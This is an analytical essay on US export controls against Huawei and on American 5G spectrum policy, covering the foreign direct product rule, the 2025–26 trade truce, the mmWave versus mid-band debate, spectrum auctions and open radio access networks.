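Three Republican senators, Tom Cotton, Ben Sasse and Marco Rubio, wrote to her three days later. In the letter, quoted in Nextgov's *Republican Senators Question Commerce Nominee’s Commitment to Keep Up Huawei Pressure* (2021), they asked whether she could conceive of any scenario in which she would delist Huawei or relax the foreign direct product rule for 5G technology, and warned that a nominee without enough resolve might meet "substantial opposition from Congress". By 4 February she had answered in writing that she knew of "no reason" to take Huawei or ZTE off the list, according to TechCentral's *Biden commerce pick sees no reason to pull Huawei from blacklist* (2021).

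That did not satisfy everyone, since a nominee who knew of no reason could still find one later. McCaul (2021) recounts in *Raimondo has won confirmation, but the fight to restrict export technology* that he and 19 other House members urged the Senate to wait for a firm commitment and persuaded one senator to place a hold on her nomination. The Senate confirmed her in March anyway, and Huawei remained listed throughout her term.

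The senators' question had a weakness, because a listing's effect depends on how many licences the department grants. Between November 2020 and April 2021, under both presidents, the department approved 113 licences for sales to Huawei, nominally worth about $61 billion and mostly for less advanced products. The government could therefore have greatly eased the pressure on Huawei without delisting it.

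### How American law reached a Taiwanese chip

The Kirin 9000, a processor for Huawei's most expensive phones, shows what changed in 2020. Huawei's chip company, HiSilicon, designed it with American software. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactured it, partly on American machines.

Under the May 2019 rules, TSMC could keep supplying such a chip because it was a Taiwanese product with too little controlled American material to count as an American export. The Cato Institute warned that supporters of wider controls underestimated the costs of those controls.

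In May 2020 the Commerce Department closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule. A factory anywhere in the world now needed an American licence to deliver a chip that Huawei had designed if the chip was made with certain American machines or software. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries in mid-September. The May rule covered only Huawei's own designs, so Huawei might have turned to a standard phone chip from another designer, such as MediaTek of Taiwan. In August the department extended the rule to any chip made with the listed American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale.

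The rule works because TSMC cannot easily do without American machines and has far more to lose in the United States than it earned from Huawei. The May version also gave Britain its stated reason for reversing course on Huawei in July 2020. If Trump had permanently traded away the pressure on Huawei's chips at Osaka, the British ban might not have followed. This supports Rogin's side better than any argument in the ZTE column.

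### Huawei's losses and recovery

Huawei launched its Mate 40 phones in October 2020 with Kirin 9000 chips that it had stockpiled and could not replace. The following month it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, because it could no longer get the chips it needed. In 2021 its total revenue fell by 29 percent, to about 637 billion yuan, and its consumer business shrank by almost half. Part of that drop reflects the sale of Honor.

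In August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. In *Huawei is back, and the need to keep it out of 5G*, Wilezol (2024) credited the company with a "vampiric ability to come back from the dead". Huawei's revenue reached 862 billion yuan in 2024, close to its 2020 record of 891 billion. Its Ascend processors have also become the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips.

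The harshest assessment is ITIF's *Backfire* (2025), which concludes that Huawei is more innovative than before the controls and that sanctions often hurt American competitiveness more than China's. ITIF is a Washington think tank that favours policies to promote innovation. Others had predicted something similar. CNAS's *The 5G Fight Is Bigger Than Huawei* (2019) warned of a Pyrrhic victory, and TechCentral's *Trump's Huawei attack is a grave mistake* (2019) compared the listing to a nuclear missile.

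Huawei has recovered, but this doesn't prove that the controls caused it to innovate. The company had owned a chip design business since 2004, and Beijing was already paying to replace foreign semiconductors. China also didn't make all the replacements. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside an Ascend processor, apparently obtained through another customer in breach of the rules. Huawei also lost about three years in the phone business, and its customers abroad had time to choose other brands. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes a middle position that fits this record better: controls can delay China's progress but cannot by themselves secure a lasting American lead.

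Huawei's dependence on American technology gave U.S. negotiators the most leverage in 2019 and 2020. Each part that Huawei learned to replace reduced what Beijing would concede in return for relief from the restrictions. Anyone who expected substitutes from the start therefore had a reason to trade the restrictions early. New Paradigms Forum's *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Huawei* treats the company as a tool of the Chinese state and its military, and a negotiator who shared that view would prefer the three-year delay to an early deal.

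### The affiliates rule and the truce

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Before that, a listed firm could order American goods through a new subsidiary under another name until the department found and listed the subsidiary. Under the new rule, exporters had to check ownership themselves.

China protested and announced broad new restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that Washington then suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. Beijing paused its newest rare-earth controls for the same period.

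The United States had thus suspended an anti-evasion rule in return for supplies it had been able to buy a month earlier. Foreign Affairs' *How Xi Played Trump* argues that Beijing's concessions only restored the position before Trump's April 2025 tariffs, and that China gave up almost nothing and discovered how much leverage it had. The exchange closely resembles what Rogin described in his book, with one large difference. In 2018 ZTE needed American parts and China had little to threaten in return, but by 2025 American factories needed Chinese metals, so refusing to bargain would have done the United States much more harm.

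Neither government has turned the truce into a settlement. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two sides extended it by only two months, and American officials complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January 2027. China suspended its controls on 16 American organisations for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China also postponed until 27 January a near-ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony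 to the United States.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two leaders met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, and left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. A new American rule took effect the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and makes it harder for chip designers without American approval to use foreign factories. The administration was therefore keeping one control suspended to preserve the truce while tightening others.

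Rhodium Group's study *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) estimates the stakes in AI by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington makes deals, the American lead falls to between three and five times by 2030. If it enforces its controls strictly, the lead is 17 times if Chinese chip production disappoints, but only five times if production goes well. How much security a president gives up in a bargain therefore depends heavily on how many good chips Huawei and its Chinese suppliers can make.

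## Was the United States building the wrong kind of 5G?

In April 2019 Rogin argued in The Washington Post that the United States was building an inferior 5G network, and compared it to Betamax, the Sony videotape format that lost the market to VHS in the 1980s. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reprinted the column without his byline as *On 5G, the US is building Betamax while China builds VHS*. ITIF's *Too Early to Panic in the Race for 5G* (2019), a reply published the same month, names him as the author.

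At a White House event on 12 April, Trump promised to win "the race" to 5G and announced a large auction of radio frequencies. Rogin objected in his column that the plan committed the country to mmWave (24 to 300 gigahertz), while most other countries, especially China, were using sub-6 (below 6 gigahertz). An administration official told him, "So we are winning a race that no one else is running."

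### Why the frequency matters

Radio waves get shorter as their frequency rises. A wave is about nine centimetres long at 3.4 gigahertz and about one centimetre long at 28 gigahertz. A simple antenna for the shorter wave is smaller and catches less energy, so in open air the received power falls with the square of the frequency. Since 28 gigahertz is about 8.2 times 3.4, a phone at the same distance receives roughly one sixty-eighth of the power.

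Engineers can recover much of that loss by putting many small antennas in one panel and focusing the signal into a beam. The beam then has to follow the phone as it moves. Walls, leaves and the user's body can block it. Longer waves lose less strength in most walls and bend more easily around obstacles.

Short range is expensive because a base station's coverage area shrinks with the square of its range. An operator whose signals reach a third as far needs about nine times as many sites. *Without the Right Spectrum, Is 5G All That?* (McBeath, 2019) cites PCMag tests in Chicago, where Verizon's mmWave sites reached 350 to 600 feet. Verizon had given the magazine figures of 800 to 3,000 feet.

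The advantage of mmWave is capacity. Wider channels carry more data, and the high frequencies had plenty of room for them and few existing users. Someone standing near one of Verizon's sites got a very fast connection.

### The argument in the column

Rogin drew on *The 5G Ecosystem* (Medin and Louie, 2019), a report for the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. The report included a Google estimate of the coverage carriers could provide from 72,735 existing towers and rooftops. Those sites would bring 100 megabits per second to 11.6 percent of the population with mmWave equipment and 57.4 percent with sub-6 equipment, although Google assumed a narrower block of frequencies for sub-6. To reach 72 percent with mmWave, carriers would need about 13 million base stations on utility poles, costing $400 billion.

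The estimate left out the blocking effect of bodies and vehicles, so it probably made mmWave look better than it was. But the $400 billion was for a nearly national mmWave network, and Verizon was planning for major urban areas. Google, where Medin was an executive, also had a stake in the debate because it was developing software to manage shared frequencies.

American carriers had turned to mmWave largely because the government, particularly the Pentagon, held most of the frequencies between 3 and 5 gigahertz that other countries were using for 5G. Rogin expected those countries to make sub-6 the global norm. Chinese suppliers, which already led in sub-6 equipment, would then sell more of it and gain more influence over technical standards, while American companies that had specialised in mmWave would struggle to export.

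He also warned that American forces abroad would depend on local networks with Chinese components, and that the frequencies they used at home would be crowded there with driverless cars and Huawei phones. Since the Pentagon would have to share frequencies overseas anyway, he wrote, it might as well learn to do so now. Medin and Louie went further and told the Pentagon to prepare for a "post-Western" wireless ecosystem in which it should assume that any network was open to attack.

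Rogin compared the situation to Japan's in the 1990s, when the country had advanced mobile phones but built them to standards that no other country adopted. The rest of the world overtook it, and the Japanese call the result "Galapagos syndrome". Rogin said that Trump had made his decision, but that the government should also research ways of sharing sub-6 frequencies so that the country could change course if mmWave failed.

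The column contains one significant error. Rogin wrote that sub-6 spectrum in the United States was "reserved exclusively for Pentagon use", but American mobile phones had always run on frequencies below 6 gigahertz. Medin and Louie had said only that most of the 3 and 4 gigahertz range was federal. The difference matters because some of the best frequencies for 5G belonged to satellite companies and the carrier Sprint, and the government could open those to 5G without moving any radars.

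The videotape comparison is also too strong. A Betamax recorder could not play a VHS tape, but the same 5G standard covers both sets of frequencies, and one phone can use both. Medin and Louie mention a Samsung modem that used both. An American carrier could therefore start with mmWave and add sub-6 later, though this would take extra money and time. Their argument about Chinese scale also has a gap, since they concede that the American market is too small to stop Chinese suppliers from growing elsewhere. Ericsson and Nokia were already selling sub-6 equipment to the rest of the world, whatever American carriers chose.

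### Who stood to gain

According to Rogin, the winners were AT&T, Verizon, the White House economic adviser Larry Kudlow, and Ajit Pai, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial frequencies. The losers were companies that hoped to profit from shared military spectrum, above all Rivada, which had the backing of the investor Peter Thiel and employed the Republican strategist Karl Rove as a lobbyist. Newt Gingrich, the former House speaker, and Brad Parscale, Trump's campaign manager, also wanted the Pentagon to share its spectrum. Both denied having a financial interest.

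Rivada wanted to build a single national network on Pentagon frequencies and sell capacity on it to other providers, with the military keeping priority. Opponents called this nationalisation, a label that had persisted since January 2018, when a White House memo proposing a government-led 5G network leaked. Declan Ganley, Rivada's chief executive, told Bloomberg (*Gingrich Opens Rift With Trump on 5G*) that his network would be privately funded and that Rivada would pay the government for the frequencies. ITIF dismissed the plan as "rent-seeking pure and simple". Duan (2019) worried about how Rivada could use its patents against competitors.

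Pressman (2019) writes in *Forget Rural Internet* that the real purpose of the April event was to kill this lobbying effort. The auction had been planned since the year before for the second half of 2019, and the $20 billion for rural internet extended an existing programme. Trump said a government-led network "won't be nearly as good, nearly as fast". The carriers had their own lobbyists and far more money. Corr (2019), in *5G Fight With China*, puts AT&T's 2018 lobbying expenses at $18.5 million and Verizon's at $12.1 million.

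Rivada's allies kept lobbying. Emails obtained by the watchdog group American Oversight show that Gingrich pressed Pai repeatedly that spring and sent him a report urging the Pentagon to invite proposals for spectrum sharing. The Pentagon did so in September 2020. Members of Congress from both parties objected, and CNN reported that the White House was trying to rush through what amounted to a no-bid contract for Rivada. Ganley sued CNN for defamation in Ireland. Rivada never built the network and turned to satellites.

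Rogin's remedy would have helped Rivada, but he asked only for research and disclosed who was paying whom. People not aligned with Rivada also supported the technical complaint. Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democratic FCC commissioner, said the country would have to "pivot to mid-band", the frequencies between roughly 1 and 7 gigahertz. Michael O'Rielly, a Republican commissioner, said the agency's work on those frequencies lagged behind its work on mmWave. T-Mobile's technology chief said mmWave would never grow beyond small pockets in dense cities, although he was also attacking a competitor.

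### The reply from the FCC and the carriers

The official defence was that nobody had chosen one type of frequency over another. An FCC spokesman told Bloomberg that strong 5G networks needed low, middle and high frequencies, and that the agency would auction some lower ones the following year. CTIA, the carriers' trade group, made the same point. Verizon's chief executive, Hans Vestberg, said mmWave had met the company's expectations, but told investors that Verizon would extend it only as far as was "economically sustainable".

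Speed was the better argument for mmWave. Medin and Louie estimated that the government typically needed about ten years to move federal users off a set of frequencies and at least five to arrange sharing, whereas the FCC could auction mmWave licences immediately. Rogin himself called mmWave the "faster approach".

ITIF agreed with Rogin that the United States was behind on mid-band spectrum and "desperately" needed more, but said he was wrong to treat the choice as either-or. In its view, the quickest source was the satellite companies, not the Pentagon. The companies could be paid to give up part of their frequencies.

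### What American carriers use now

What followed was roughly what ITIF had suggested. Between December 2020 and February 2021, the FCC auctioned 280 megahertz of former satellite spectrum known as the C-band for $81.2 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction 107*. Verizon, the main champion of mmWave, spent nearly $45.5 billion of that, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Announces Winning Bidders in C-band Auction*. AT&T spent about $23.5 billion. The buyers also had to pay an estimated $14 billion to move the satellite operators. This spending suggests that the buyers did not believe mmWave could carry a national network.

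GSMA's *The Evolution of Mid-Band Mobile Spectrum in the US* (2026) shows the results, using more than 30 million measurements from ten large American cities in one week of June 2025. Mid-band accounted for 85 to 91 percent of mobile connections, including 4G, and low frequencies accounted for the rest. The charts have no category for mmWave. T-Mobile runs its 5G mainly at around 2.6 gigahertz, on frequencies it acquired with Sprint in 2020, while AT&T and Verizon mostly use frequencies around 3.5 gigahertz. GSMA wants more mid-band for its members, but its measurements come from Ookla, whose speed-testing app people use on all three networks.

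PhoneArena, also citing Ookla, reports that T-Mobile has 253 megahertz of mid-band spectrum in use, compared with 161 for Verizon and 151 for AT&T. All three networks improved in the first half of 2026, according to *AT&T, T-Mobile, and Verizon Trade Wins in H1 2026* (Marcus, 2026), which draws on more than 3 million tests nationwide.

So Rogin was right that mmWave could not be the basis of American 5G, but wrong to fear that the country would be stuck with it. The detour did cause a delay. China's operators launched mid-band 5G in late 2019, while Verizon and AT&T did not switch on their C-band frequencies until January 2022.

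The United States may still face a milder form of the isolation he predicted. It has opened all 1,200 megahertz of the 6 gigahertz band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses. According to GSMA, countries with 80 percent of the world's population plan to use the upper part of the band for mobile networks. CSIS's *Spectrum Allocations and Twenty-First-Century National Security* calls the American emphasis on unlicensed frequencies a strategic blunder that lets China lead in industrial uses.

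### The Pentagon's frequencies

The military has given up less spectrum than Rogin hoped. In 2021 the FCC auctioned 100 megahertz of federal spectrum between 3.45 and 3.55 gigahertz for about $21.9 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *FCC Auction 110 for mid-band 5G spectrum gets $21.9B in winning bids*, and carriers there must still coordinate with government users. The Pentagon had wanted to keep control over access to everything from 3.1 to 3.55 gigahertz. Defense One's *Block the Pentagon's 5G Power Play* (2020) said that range was about 40 percent of the mid-band spectrum available for 5G and urged Congress to refuse.

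Congress then let the FCC's power to hold auctions lapse in March 2023 and restored it only in July 2025. The new law orders the government to find at least 800 megahertz for auction, but Fierce Network's *FCC finally gets its auction authority back* notes that the law excludes two military ranges, 3.1 to 3.45 and 7.4 to 8.4 gigahertz. Senator Fischer's office (2025) praised the law for preventing commercial users from sharing certain Pentagon frequencies until 2034. The lower range is next to the frequencies that AT&T and Verizon now depend on, and Congress has ruled out for nine years the sharing there that Rogin wanted the government to explore.

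Other federal frequencies may move sooner. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that manages them, is studying the 4.4 gigahertz band with the aim of transferring it to carriers for 6G, according to Telecompaper's *US NTIA begins study of federally held 4.4 GHz band*. In 2019, Medin and Louie urged the Pentagon to share some of its frequencies in that range. Neenan (2026) reported in October, in *NTIA on Track to Finish Spectrum Study by December*, that the agency would soon finish another study, of frequencies just above 7 gigahertz.

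The next large sale will again come from the satellite companies. *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Passes Restoring FCC Auction Authority*, a law firm's summary, identifies the upper C-band, from 3.98 to 4.2 gigahertz, as the only band the law specifically requires the FCC to auction. The FCC was ready to begin the auction process in November 2026, according to Law360's *FCC To Kick Off Upper C-Band Auction In Wireless Biz Boost*. A smaller auction in June raised $3.57 billion, partly to pay for replacing rural carriers' Huawei equipment, according to SatNews' *$3.57 Billion Milestone* (2026).

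### The missing American supplier

Even with better frequencies, the United States would still need someone to build the network. Rogin wrote that no American company made "core telecommunications equipment". That was true of base stations, but Cisco does sell equipment for core networks. The Hudson Institute thought the lack of an American supplier was a main reason allies were so hard to persuade.

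ITIF doubted that anyone could create an American manufacturer from scratch, given how much Huawei spent on research. It suggested mergers between American companies and European suppliers, or a greater role for American software. The Trump administration leaned towards software. The Council on Foreign Relations described a plan by Chris Krebs, then the government's cybersecurity chief, for more research into open radio access networks.

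In a conventional radio access network, one supplier's antennas, computers and software work properly only with each other. Medin and Louie warned that an operator with Huawei base stations might even have trouble using another company's core network. An open network uses published interfaces between the parts, so an operator can buy antennas from one company and software from another. An American software company could then compete without making a whole system.

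The largest American contract for an open network still went to a European company. In December 2023 AT&T chose Ericsson for a five-year programme worth up to $14 billion. Dish, a satellite television company now owned by EchoStar, followed the open model more closely, building a national network with software from Mavenir, a Texas company. In August 2025 EchoStar agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and to carry its mobile customers over AT&T's network. According to PhoneArena's *Huge AT&T move unseats Verizon, threatens T-Mobile's 5G crown*, AT&T has since used the 3.45 gigahertz spectrum at 23,000 sites, and the company reports that download speeds on phones have risen by up to 80 percent.
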